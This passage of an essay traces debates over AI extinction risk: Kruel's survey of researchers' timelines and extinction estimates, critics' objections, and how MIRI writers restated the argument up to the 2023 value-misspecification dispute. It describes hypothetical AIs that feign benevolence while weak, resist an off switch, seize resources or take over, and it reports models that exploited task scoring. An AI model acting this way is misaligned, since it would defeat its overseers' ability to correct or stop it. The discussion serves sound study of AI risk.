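In the final version of that question, Kruel asked how likely it was that a self-modifying AI would cause human extinction within 100 years, and specified that the AI was "not provably non-dangerous, if that is even possible". He added the 100-year limit after Kevin Korb of Monash University pointed out that humans are certain to go extinct eventually.

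The question is conditional, which means that respondents had to suppose that somebody builds such an AI. Write M for somebody building it and E for extinction because of it. Kruel asked for P(E | M), but the chance of extinction from this source is

P(E) = P(M) × P(E | M).

The question asked how likely the machine would be to kill everyone if someone built it. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of anyone building it this century, and a 20 per cent chance that it would then kill everyone, should answer 20 per cent. If they forget the condition, they will answer 2 per cent, and several people apparently did forget it. John Tromp, who studied algorithms and the game of Go, said that machines would not, in his lifetime, match humans' ability to speed up their own extinction. Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona said that the chance was "near zero" from where he sat that day.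 Neither answer is much help in judging what would happen if the machine existed.

The phrase "not provably non-dangerous" causes a different problem. It applies to any machine that nobody can prove safe, though it sounds like a description of a dangerous one. Leo Pape, a postdoctoral researcher in Schmidhuber's group, said that people could not prove anything about the operation of even the simplest actual machines, and that air travel would be a lot safer if they could. If he was right, the phrase covers every machine. For someone who thinks a proof is possible, it covers only the AIs whose builders didn't produce one. Two researchers with the same opinion of AI could therefore give different answers because they disagreed about whether safety can be proved.

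An earlier, worse version of the question asked about "badly done AI". Abram Demski, then a doctoral student, pointed out that badly done AI must have some bad consequences by definition. The wording could raise a respondent's estimate, or lower it if the respondent decided that the questioner's worries came from films.

A reader suggested asking people how important it would be to make a powerful self-improving AI safe if one became possible in 100 years. Kruel objected that this was like asking people how important their lives were to them, because the disagreement was about the hypothesis itself. The reader had also proposed asking separately how likely the hypothesis was and what would follow if it were true. Asking both questions would have answered Kruel's objection and shown which part each researcher doubted.

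Demski came closest to doing this. Kruel interviewed him because a LessWrong contributor had said he was afraid of him, as someone who wrote brilliant comments on the site and still accepted payment to help design a self-improving AGI. Demski listed five things that would together make extinction quite likely, and gave each a rough probability:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| The AI has long-term goals of its own | 0.1 |
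| Nobody has socialised it | 0.1 |
| It finds spare computing power on the internet | 0.9 |
| It has a goal that is very bad for humans | 0.5 |
| No other AI is comparably capable | 0.1 |

The product is 0.00045, which Demski rounded up to 0.001 to allow for other scenarios. The result is very sensitive to his guesses. Raising the three probabilities of 0.1 to 0.3 would make the product about 0.012, or 27 times as high. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that they are independent, but builders careless enough to skip the socialising might also be careless about the goal. Demski said that he had looked for factors that reduced the risk and multiplied them together so that it got smaller and smaller, and he wondered whether this reflected the world or only his method.

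A few years earlier, Yudkowsky had asked Demski on the telephone whether he would publish the correct logic for an AI if he found it. Demski said yes, so Yudkowsky would not work with him. Demski afterwards tried to show by calculation that he was right to keep working on AI, but the result barely supported him.

### Dates and probabilities

AI Impacts found that 20 respondents gave complete answers about dates. Their median dates for a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of the AI Kruel described were 2025, 2035 and 2070. AI Impacts also listed 27 people whose answers were detailed enough to use, including 10 AGI researchers, 13 other AI researchers, a futurist and three people from none of these groups.

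People who worked on general AI gave very different answers from people who did not, which the median does not show. Twelve people gave all three dates in Kruel's four group instalments on LessWrong and his separate interviews of Demski and Shane Legg. The first eight in this table worked on AGI or wrote about it at length.

| Respondent | 10% | 50% | 90% | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
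| Richard Loosemore | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 | Rejected the question |
| Monica Anderson | 2020 | 2026 | 2034 | 0.00% |
| Abram Demski | 2017 | 2027 | 2062 | 0.1% |
| Shane Legg | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Pei Wang | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 | Saw little sense in a probability |
| J. Storrs Hall | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 | Unlikely but not inconceivable |
| Eray Özkural | 2025 | 2030 | 2045 | Depends on the AI's objectives |
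| Laurent Orseau | 2017 | 2032 | 2100 | Low, if people take the risk seriously |
| Nils Nilsson | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 | 0.01% this century |
| Brandon Rohrer | 2032 | 2052 | 2072 | Under 1% |
| Tim Finin | in 20 years | in 100 years | in 200 years | 0.1% |
| Kevin Korb | 2050 | 2200 | 2500 | Expected AI to behave reasonably |

All eight AGI researchers expected at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2032, and none of the other four respondents expected that before 2050. The overall median of 2035 therefore depends a good deal on how many people from each group replied. The AGI researchers may have given earlier dates because they knew more about the subject, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Legg, Demski, Rohrer and Finin also answered an older version of the question, which asked about human-level intelligence.

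Researchers who expected human-level AI sooner were not more worried about extinction. Loosemore gave the earliest dates and thought that making AI safe was essential but "not a difficult task at all". Nilsson gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would go from human-level to massively superhuman within five years, and a 50 per cent chance that this would happen within days, but only a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction this century. One reader found these estimates incongruous. Perhaps Nilsson was still thinking of a machine that does people's jobs, and saw no reason for it to have any other goal. He still wanted a little more money for safety research immediately, and much more as AGI came closer.

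The people who gave the highest figures expected machines to displace humans, and were not predicting an accident. Donald Loveland, a retired specialist in automated theorem proving, put the chance of eventual extinction at 95 per cent because he expected artificial minds to replace humans as the next stage of evolution. Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance, and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber avoided the problem of dates by rating the chance of being wiped out as "Low for the next few months".

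The answers are good evidence that many established researchers dismissed the danger, and that some of those building AGI expected it within twenty years. They don't show what share of AI researchers held either view. The answers also weren't independent, because Kruel's email named the earlier respondents and some people had read the earlier interviews. Peter Bentley of University College London wrote that he agreed with Hayes. Others saw how LessWrong readers had treated earlier respondents. One contributor said that he had answered because Kruel asked, and that the readers now thought he was an idiot.

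A far larger survey by Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), collected answers from 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Kruel's respondents generally gave earlier dates, for a less demanding target, and were much more dismissive of the risk of extinction.

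LessWrong readers also disagreed about what to conclude from the dismissals. One found Hayes's instalment depressing, and another replied that it was great news, because the experts thought everything would be fine. A third answered that if the danger was real, the experts' confidence made it worse, since people who don't see a threat won't prevent it. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on how much the experts knew about the question. A chess programmer's opinion of general AI is some evidence, though probably less than his title suggests. One commenter thought that, apart from Nilsson, the four researchers in the first group instalment seemed not to know Omohundro's argument about AI drives. Kruel doubted it would have changed their minds, because it had not convinced him.

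### Why most of them were not worried

Hayes put the chance of extinction at zero and called the whole idea "ludicrous." He argued that nobody was trying to build a machine with ambitions. He imagined a superintelligent question-answering system as an unworldly boffin who thinks about whatever people ask and otherwise wants to be left alone. He thought it would have no emotional stance towards humans, friendly or unfriendly.

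A reader replied that this was the problem, because a machine that cares only about answering a hard question, and not about people, might turn everything within reach into computers to answer it. Another reader said that this would not necessarily happen. Hayes is right about a program that works on a question with the hardware it has and then stops. But the first reader's concern does apply to a machine that plans how best to get the answer, since its plan could include acquiring more hardware. Özkural wanted the kind of program that Hayes described and advised against building autonomous agents at all. Orseau also thought that a system that could only answer questions was the safest, but he doubted that it would become as clever as people wanted, because it could not learn by acting. That gives builders a reason to move from Hayes's kind of program to a machine that plans.

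Cohen was confident because he thought a machine that could understand what it read was far beyond what anyone could build. He expected such a machine to become vastly more productive than humans within days, weeks or months. Language models now answer questions about a text better than most children do. Either Cohen was wrong about how quickly that productivity would follow, or he meant something by "understand" that the models still lack.

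Other researchers doubted that a machine as intelligent as a person could quickly make itself much more so. Uther asked why fifty researchers in a laboratory, who are surely cleverer together than any one of them, do not design a still cleverer laboratory, and so on without end. An anonymous expert made the same point about the many people who had worked on AI and "haven't added up to even a single human". Hall's answer to another question suggests a reply. He said that someone with a human-level AI could make 20,000 copies of it and organise them like Google, which no laboratory can do with its best researcher. But Hall thought the difficulty would then be economic, and copies also need computing power, which Demski expected to be the limit. Demski put the chance of massive self-improvement within five years very near zero if the AI could not get more processing power, and at 90 per cent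 if it could.

Anderson, who ran a small company doing AI research, argued that intelligence itself has a ceiling. She referred Kruel to her article *Problem Solved: Unfriendly AI*, which *h+ Magazine* published in December 2010. In her interview, she reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is for predicting what will happen, so a cleverer machine is one that predicts better.
2. The everyday world is too complex for anyone to predict very well, however much computing power they have.
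3. Adding more AIs makes the world more complex, and so harder to predict.
4. Every intelligence must therefore make mistakes, and people can unplug one that makes mistakes.

One researcher concluded that ten people with pitchforks and ten copies of last year's best AI could always unplug the newest one. A reader complained about her estimate of 0.00 per cent, saying he would not give a probability that low even to the claim that God created the universe 6,000 years ago. Someone else suggested that she had rounded to two decimal places and meant less than 1 in 20,000.

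Her point about complexity is a good reason to doubt stories in which a machine foresees everything. But to win a conflict, a machine has to predict only somewhat better than its opponents, who face the same complexity. Generals make mistakes constantly, and some have still conquered large countries. Relying on the ten copies of last year's AI also assumes a lot. They would have to side with the people with pitchforks, and people might not notice the need to fight until the machine had done something irreversible.

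Wang and Hall objected to the demand that an AI be proven safe before it is built. Wang held that people would have to educate an AI to be friendly, and asked what would have happened if the Wright brothers had been told to prove aeroplanes safe before building one. Hall compared the demand to banning babies until their DNA could be used to prove they would never sin. A reader thought a fairer comparison was proving that a baby was not a sociopath, since he could live with an AI that occasionally lied and felt something like remorse. This is a better standard, but nobody had said how to test a machine for remorse. A crash by the Wright brothers also could not have killed everyone, and whether an AGI failure could is the point in dispute.

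Several respondents thought that safety depended on the design. Hall wanted builders to test AIs with ordinary quality-assurance methods, and expected any extinction to come from a military doomsday device. Loosemore believed, as he argued in his later essay, that people who used designs with unstable motives would never get them intelligent enough to be dangerous. He therefore rejected the question about extinction, which required respondents to suppose that somebody had done so. He otherwise agreed with the Institute more than almost anyone did, and was nearly certain that a well-designed AGI could quickly improve itself. Wang did not expect this, so an error about design would matter much less on his view than on Loosemore's.

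### The researcher who was worried

Legg had worked with Marcus Hutter on AIXI, and the Institute had awarded him a $10,000 prize. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. He put the probability of human extinction within about a year of something like human-level AI at 5 to 50 per cent, but thought nobody had a good estimate. He thought a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would probably do it efficiently, so he did not expect prolonged suffering.

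Legg did not share all of the Institute's views. He expected the team that built the first human-level AGI to make it superhuman, and the machine to improve itself only afterwards. He didn't know how fast that self-improvement would go, and wrote that it "could be very fast, could be impossible". He also thought that abstract work on safety would be shaky until people understood how an AGI would work. Demski said something similar, and both views were close to what Wang told Muehlhauser. A reader objected that researchers can study a range of designs, and check which are safe, without building any of them. That seems right for a design somebody has already described, but Legg's complaint was that nobody yet had such a design.

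Legg had co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, before Kruel interviewed him. He later told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had both thought his prediction of human-level AI was pretty crazy, until they changed their minds in 2023. Even very distinguished researchers could dismiss an early date in 2011 and later accept one. This is a reason not to give much weight to the confident answers of zero in Kruel's interviews, though it does not show that Legg was right about extinction.

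### The sorcerer's apprentice

Of the 24 people in the four group instalments and the interviews with Legg and Demski, 23 answered at least some of Kruel's questions. The other, Alan Bundy of Edinburgh, questioned the assumptions behind the questions instead. Only three of the 23 clearly discussed the danger Loosemore and Muehlhauser argued about most, that an AI would misread its goal.

Demski worried about industrial systems built to maximise something useful, such as cash flow or clicks on advertisements, that later became able to plan for themselves. He hoped there would be many such systems and that they would have to cooperate with people and with one another. Özkural imagined an AI built to learn as much as possible about the world, as a good scientist does, and said it might take over the solar system to get more computing power. He thought even an AI built to love life might decide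 to scan humanity and archive it for later use.

Peter Gacs told a story that is arguably a fourth example. The United States and the Soviet Union each ask a computer how to win a nuclear war, and each computer advises its owners to bomb their own capital first. The Americans ignore the advice, while the Soviets follow it and win. Gacs meant the story as a warning about handing decisions to machines, but the Soviets also got the victory they had asked for in a way they would hardly have chosen.

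Uther wrote that the likely trouble with AI was less like *Terminator* and more like the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot stop it when the house floods. He found this kind of problem less worrying because the AI would not, in general, be trying to hurt anyone.

A LessWrong reader called the comparison true and important, and said many of the other experts had missed it. But he thought Uther's lack of worry showed that Uther had not considered all the ways such an AI could go horribly wrong. Another reader wanted Kruel to mention the apprentice in his emails, so that fewer researchers would reply that *Terminator* was fiction.

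The reader was right about the lack of malice, and a broom does not hunt for survivors, but people can still drown in a flood that nobody intended. Uther gave a better reason for calm when he said that it isn't hard to build in an off switch. The apprentice is in trouble because he does not know the word that stops the broom. A switch would have saved him if he had reached it in time and the broom had no reason to keep him from it. A machine that understood what the switch did might have such a reason, because it could not carry more water once it was off.

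Uther also knew how hard it is to state a goal properly. Answering a different question, he described automatic programming, a field in which computers write programs from a description of what people want. He said the computers were quite effective at writing the programs, and the main difficulty had been specifying what the programs should do.

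## How the objections changed the way the argument was stated

In October 2010, anyone who wanted to check the Institute's case for AI risk had to piece it together from blog posts and conversations. By September 2013 its supporters could cite papers, and they argued differently. They relied less on the claim that friendly minds are rare among possible minds, and more on the claim that many kinds of agent would share certain instrumental goals. They sometimes replaced "intelligence" with "optimization power". When critics objected that a superintelligent machine would know what people meant, supporters replied that it would, but that it would pursue its own goal anyway.

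Each of the four changes came after an objection. The drafts, dates and citations give fairly good evidence that the critics prompted the answer about knowing, but much weaker evidence that they prompted the other three changes.

### Papers with numbered claims

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, reviewed the evidence on three claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100; that if it arrives, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow; and that an uncontrolled rise of superhuman AI could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit them enormously. Separating the claims lets a critic accept the first and dispute the second, which is hard to do when the argument is spread across a few hundred blog posts. The chapter looks like a response to Goertzel, who had asked for a clear written argument in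 2010.

Its history mostly suggests otherwise. In *Singularity Call For Papers*, Carl Shulman had already urged LessWrong readers to submit work to an academic conference with a deadline of 7 May 2010, almost six months before Goertzel's post. He thought good papers would help make the field legitimate, and he had heard that the Institute might pay some authors' travel costs.

The chapter began with a call for essays for a Springer book. The call appeared in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Hypothesis* (2010) on 9 November 2010, eleven days after Goertzel's post, and eleven days is very little time to plan an academic volume. *Motivation (David Chalmers)* (2010), posted on the book's website later that month, presents Chalmers's essay as the motivation.

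The call for abstracts that the Lifeboat Foundation carried set a deadline of 15 January 2011. Salamon and Bostrom (2011) published their abstract for *The Intelligence Explosion* that month, with the subtitle the chapter would keep, "Evidence and Import". The paper was therefore planned before the Institute hired Muehlhauser, eight months later. Salamon and Bostrom cited Chalmers and a survey of experts that Goertzel had co-written, but they did not cite Goertzel's post.

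Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, put part of a second draft on LessWrong in December 2011 (*Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*). He had a preprint up by 31 March 2012 (*Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*). Karnofsky published his criticisms in May 2012, too late to have prompted the preprint.

In his first dialogue with Goertzel, Muehlhauser gave the credit to Chalmers and none to Goertzel. He said that Chalmers had written his paper after speaking at the Institute's 2009 summit, and that without him such an article might still not exist.

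The abstract stated the risk more strongly than the finished chapter's numbered claims did, which bears on Goertzel's complaint. In January 2011, Salamon and Bostrom wrote that without careful design, a sufficiently powerful AI would be *likely* to change the world so much that people could no longer live in it. That is very close to the Scary Idea. The third numbered claim of the 2012 chapter is only that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy what people value, although the chapter also says that self-improving AI "may be detrimental by default". The change may reflect Goertzel's criticism or the ordinary caution of writing for peer reviewers. The chapter did not defend the claim he had challenged, and in March 2012 Muehlhauser conceded that nobody had yet defended it to his satisfaction.

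Hibbard's influence is easier to see. In their chapter for the same book, Muehlhauser and Helm set aside machines that maximise a reward signal, because of wireheading. They consider instead a utility function that assigns value to states of the world, citing a 2012 paper by Hibbard. In doing so they use his mathematics but do not answer his objection that they were too pessimistic about machines learning human values.

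### Shared instrumental goals in place of random minds

Goertzel had told Salamon in person in 2010 that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. By January 2011 she and Bostrom had an argument that does not mention picking minds at random. It goes roughly as follows:

1. People will build systems that predict the results of their actions and choose the best one, because such systems are useful.
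2. A system that acts to increase some quantity X will tend to build more powerful systems that also increase X, so the goal will persist.
3. Many different goals could serve the first builders as useful stand-ins for what they really want. AIs with many of these goals would imitate benevolence while they were weak. The first powerful AI may therefore have a somewhat haphazard goal.
4. People, and the resources they need to live, are unlikely to be the arrangement of matter that best suits this goal.

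This is a much better reply to Goertzel than the one he remembered from the lecture. He planned to give his machine a goal system that looked Friendly, and the third step is a reason to doubt that builders can judge a goal system by how it looks. Suppose builders choose among ten plausible goals, of which only one is safe. If all ten make a weak AI behave well, passing every test leaves the chance that they chose the safe one at 1 in 10. If the tests exposed eight of the nine unsafe goals, passing would raise that chance to 1 in 2. So the argument depends on how much builders can learn from a weak system, and this was the real disagreement between Goertzel and the Institute.

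Goertzel may have influenced Salamon, since she heard the objection and soon afterwards wrote an argument that avoids it. But she and Bostrom took the point about persistent goals from Omohundro's work of 2007 and 2008, so at most Goertzel gave her a reason to stop using the older argument.

Muehlhauser kept using something like it. In April 2012 he told Hibbard that "billions of possible goal systems" would lead to extinction. A few days later, and less than six weeks after his concession, he wrote in his second dialogue with Goertzel that a superhuman AGI would "almost certainly" be optimising the world for something people did not want, because what they want is complex and fragile. The point about shared instrumental goals explains why a machine with a bad final goal would be dangerous, but not why builders would almost certainly give it one.

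The orthogonality thesis also got more attention that spring. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, wrote about it on LessWrong in April and May 2012. Goertzel had objected on 12 April that possibility "in principle" did not matter, but the dialogue containing his objection was not public until May, so Armstrong's April post was probably not a reply to it. By 15 May a commenter on Armstrong's second post had linked to the dialogue. Readers evidently saw that the two discussions were related, but this does not show that Goertzel prompted either post.

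Some readers doubted that the thesis was worth defending. In the discussion beneath the second dialogue between Muehlhauser and Goertzel, one asked what the point was if no AI researcher denied it, or if a critic could avoid the thesis by talking about what happens in practice. A comment there described the thesis as both stronger and weaker than the argument needed. According to the comment, it was enough to say that neither Goertzel nor anyone else knew which goals go with enormous power, so nobody had reason to think that such power by itself leads towards or away from what people value. That would have been a good answer to Goertzel's hunch about Mickey Mouse, but it would not have helped Muehlhauser defend "almost certainly".

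### "Optimization power" in place of "intelligence"

On 19 April 2012, Muehlhauser suggested the term "optimization power" to Goertzel, saying that the word "intelligence" was perhaps getting in their way. He changed his wording in that conversation because of an objection, but he probably took the new term from his paper with Helm, which he had mentioned to Goertzel in March under an earlier title.

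In the paper, Muehlhauser and Helm replace "machine superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer" because of what people associate with intelligence, a reason unconnected with Goertzel. People expect an intelligent person to be careful and socially competent, and do not expect one to be dishonest. They also like intelligence, so they tend to assume that whoever has it has other good qualities. Muehlhauser and Helm name one critic, Hall, who was among Kruel's respondents. Hall had suggested that machines might be more moral than people, partly because criminality and IQ are negatively correlated in humans. Muehlhauser and Helm replied that a machine's intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with the human minds and societies that might explain the correlation.

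The Institute had used the language of optimization before, too. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Hibbard pointed out that Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for Coherent Extrapolated Volition already called the machine a "Really Powerful Optimization Process". Salamon and Bostrom had titled a section of their abstract "AIs as optimizers".

The new term meets Hall's objection well, because nobody expects an optimizer to be modest or honest. It is less fair to Wang and Goertzel, because optimization power is only a capacity. A machine could have enormous optimization power and do nothing until someone asked, or it could have dozens of goals that gain and lose priority, as NARS does. "Superoptimizer" suggests a machine that has one goal and pursues it to the limit. The name makes it easy to forget that expecting such a machine requires an argument, though Salamon and Bostrom did give reasons for expecting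 one.

### Knowing what people mean and not caring

In March 2012 Kaj Sotala, who did paid work for the Institute, shared a draft essay arguing that human concepts are difficult for an AI and that unfriendliness is the default. Kruel replied with objections he expected critics to raise. He asked why anyone should assume an AGI would have a rigid utility function, and why a machine told "Make people happy" could not work out what people meant by it. He said Google Maps understood very little but did not misunderstand a request to go to McDonald's.

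Sotala answered that he had clearly failed to get his main point across. He argued that an AGI is its programming, so it does not read the programming and decide what it means. Hungry people do not ask what evolution was trying to accomplish with hunger and stop being hungry if the answer no longer applies. If Sotala discovered that he was a robot a scientist had built for some purpose, he would not rewrite himself to want what the scientist wanted. He thanked Kruel for the comment and said it had made him realise he needed to put these points into the essay.

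This is the clearest evidence of influence in the episode, because the writer himself said the objection had changed his text. Kruel was not persuaded. He thought an AGI would be more like a person trying to obey God's law. But such a person already wants to obey, and the question was whether the machine would. Sotala did not get round to answering Kruel, explaining that the Institute had so far preferred to pay him for other work.

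On 16 April, Muehlhauser told Hibbard that "capability does not imply motivation". Bensinger gave the fullest version of this point in September 2013, when he wrote about a genie that knows what people mean and doesn't care. He quoted Loosemore on the machine that confuses pleasure with a dopamine drip, and an unnamed critic who argued that if an AI knows what you mean by an instruction about paperclips, you can simply program it to make paperclips in the way you mean.

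Bensinger granted that a superintelligent machine would understand people, perhaps better than they understand themselves. But he replied that programmers have to write the goals of the first version, which he called the seed, before it can understand what they tell it. They cannot just instruct the seed to follow the true meaning of their sentences, because it may not yet be able to work out what that instruction means. The machine it grows into will understand perfectly, but it will act on whatever goals the programmers managed to write down. He also gave a reason to expect competence to come first. Rewarding a machine for becoming better at getting results is fairly easy, but rewarding it for giving better answers to ethical dilemmas is hard, because the programmers may not know the answers themselves.

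Bensinger's post clearly shows the critics' influence, because he quoted them in order to answer them, but much of its argument came from older work. He presented it as a follow-up to three of Yudkowsky's earlier posts and referred readers to Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky for the point that a machine could understand a command and still carry it out dangerously. Yudkowsky had told Hibbard in 2006 that the AI *is* the code, which is almost what Sotala told Kruel. The Institute already had this answer, but the critics led its supporters to put it first in their argument and to separate it from any claim about what a machine would understand.

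### "Literalness"

Muehlhauser did not always distinguish the two. He and Helm gave their Golem Genie two dangerous properties, superpower and literalness. They defined literalness to mean that the genie "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values" and violates what people would call common sense. According to a footnote, Muehlhauser had attributed both properties to machine superintelligence in 2011.

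Loosemore's objection concerns the word "recognizes". Suppose a hospital tells a machine to keep its patients comfortable. If the machine recognizes only precise specifications, it cannot interpret "comfortable", and someone will have to give it temperatures and doses. But then it will also fail to understand two nurses who say they are going to unplug it, because their conversation is no more precise than the instruction. Against a machine of this kind, it is a good objection.

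The objection fails against a machine that understands both the hospital and the nurses but has a formula for its goal, like the machine with the register of road deaths. Such a machine doesn't take language too literally, but the hospital's sentence was never its goal.

Muehlhauser told Hibbard about the Golem Genie in the same message as the slogan, and he made a useful change when he quoted the paper. The original says you must supply the genie with a set of consistent moral principles, which he replaced with "[utility function]". This fits the slogan better, because a genie could misinterpret a moral principle but would only have to calculate a utility function. But in June he again listed literalness among the dangers, so he did not abandon the claim about understanding when he adopted the one about motivation.

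Muehlhauser and Helm put it better later in the paper, where they write that common sense will not mediate the machine's pursuit of its goal. This claim is about what guides the machine's actions, so the machine could still have plenty of common sense when it predicts what people will do.

### The dispute over what the Institute had predicted

Ten years after Bensinger's post, developers had machines that were good at understanding people but far from superintelligent. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, pointed out that GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant. He argued that MIRI's main writers, Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger, should conclude that alignment (getting AIs to pursue the goals people intend) was easier than they had thought.

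Barnett did not accuse them of having said that a superintelligent machine would fail to understand human values. He distinguished three problems that the old discussions had often run together:

- **Understanding:** the AI knows what people value, though it might lie about this or stay silent.
- **Identification:** people have a function they can actually use, which tells them how good an outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person would.
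- **Caring:** the AI acts to bring about the outcomes that this function rates highly.

Barnett thought that MIRI had expected both identification and caring to be hard, and that GPT-4 was a large step towards solving identification. He quoted Soares, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares had also used the sorcerer's apprentice, the story Uther mentioned to Kruel, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Soares blamed the flood first on what the apprentice's instruction left out. Barnett could have made a stronger case with the passage about literalness, which comes closer than either of Soares's statements to predicting that a machine would not understand.

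Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of Barnett's post that he had never since 1996 thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what humans would approve of. He said the complexity of human wishes mattered because people have to get the wish into the machine's preferences, and a complicated wish is harder to get in correctly. Barnett answered that he had said nothing about superintelligences failing to understand humans. MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett had quoted, supports Yudkowsky on this point. It says that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals is not sufficient, just as people who learn what evolution "intended" sex for do not give up contraceptives.

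The two men also disagreed about an old parable. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a device resets time until the future matches its user's wish. The user wishes for his mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the device throws her out of it. The device has a button for regretted wishes and is set to avoid any future in which the user presses it, but this does not rule out a future in which a falling beam kills him as he reaches for the button. The device has no mind, so it cannot misunderstand anything, which favours Yudkowsky's reading. But Yudkowsky also wrote there about how hard it is to get all the many judgements a person would make into a wish. Barnett reasonably took GPT-4 as evidence that this had become easier.

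One commenter said everyone accepted that a superintelligence would understand people, and the dispute was about what happens before AI becomes superintelligent. The commenter said Yudkowsky had expected AIs to grasp human concepts only after becoming superintelligent, or very slightly before. Barnett's post contains some evidence for this. In 2010 someone remarked that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect machines to be so good at language so early.

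Barnett seems to be right about this, which weakens Bensinger's 2013 argument. In that argument, programmers had to set the machine's goals before it could understand them. Developers of a language model first train it on an enormous amount of human writing, then train it to behave as they want. They can therefore explain what they want to something that already knows English, but they still have to make the explanation affect what it does.

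Several commenters discussed how much information this saves. Let *K*(*V*) be the number of bits in the shortest description of human values *V*, and *K*(*V* | *M*) the number needed if the description can refer to things already in the AI's model of the world, *M*. Suppose, for illustration, that the first is 100 bits and the second is 10. Random bits would match the full description with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about one in 10³⁰, and the short one with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand. Developers don't choose goals at random, so these are not the chances of success, but the difference illustrates how much less a developer has to get right if the machine already has the concepts.

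Someone objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short description, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others replied that a person on the telephone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be built into the AI and follow its reasoning. That reply is fair, but a short description is not enough even with a good model, because "whatever gets a high rating from the trainers" is also short and fits the training about as well. One commenter suggested that what matters is which goal is simplest, given the world model, among all those that do well in training. Human values would have to be the simplest of those goals, and GPT-4's sensible answers about ethics do not show that they would be.

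Yudkowsky thought the news was bad overall. He saw the success of deep learning as a huge reason for pessimism, because nobody can see clearly what such systems are doing. The central place of language models gave him only a small reason for hope. He would not put a model's predictions of what people say about morality in charge of a superintelligence. He wanted the superintelligence to have goals such as having a low impact or "corrigibility" (roughly, letting people correct it). He said these were not in the training data, because humans do not have such values. A reader answered that people write about them a good deal. That writing gives a model the concepts, as Barnett would say, but a machine could learn all about corrigibility without being corrigible.

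About a year later Barnett wrote that he stood by the post but had worded it carelessly, and he restated his point in terms of behaviour. Around 2015, he recalled, many people on LessWrong expected an AI to follow the specific goal its designers gave it so rigidly that any small flaw in the goal would lead to disaster, whereas language models usually do what people intend. This claim is easier to test than one about what somebody meant in 2007, and the results so far are mixed. The models METR described in June 2025 could state what their users wanted but still exploited the scoring of their tasks.

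In a review of Barnett's post, another LessWrong contributor thought that MIRI had changed its mind and that others, including the reviewer, had too. The reviewer wrote that people in 2007 had believed that only a superintelligence could extract human values in a convenient form, and that it would kill everyone first, but that by 2023 a language model could extract an approximate version without killing anyone. The reviewer was disappointed that so many replies to Barnett were defensive. The argument has continued, and writers on alignment were still linking to the post in December 2025.

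In the discussion of Barnett's post, Vojta Kovarik agreed that the problem had never been one of predicting human preferences, but he restated it without some of the older wording. He thought that current language models do care about people's preferences, but he worried about whether powerful AIs would care *robustly*. They would need to have no competing goals and to apply what they had learned correctly in new situations, even when they searched much harder for ways to get what they wanted. Participants in these disputes have rarely said what would change their minds, but Kovarik said he would change his if developers made language models that users could not trick into misbehaving, without adding separate filters to catch the attempts.
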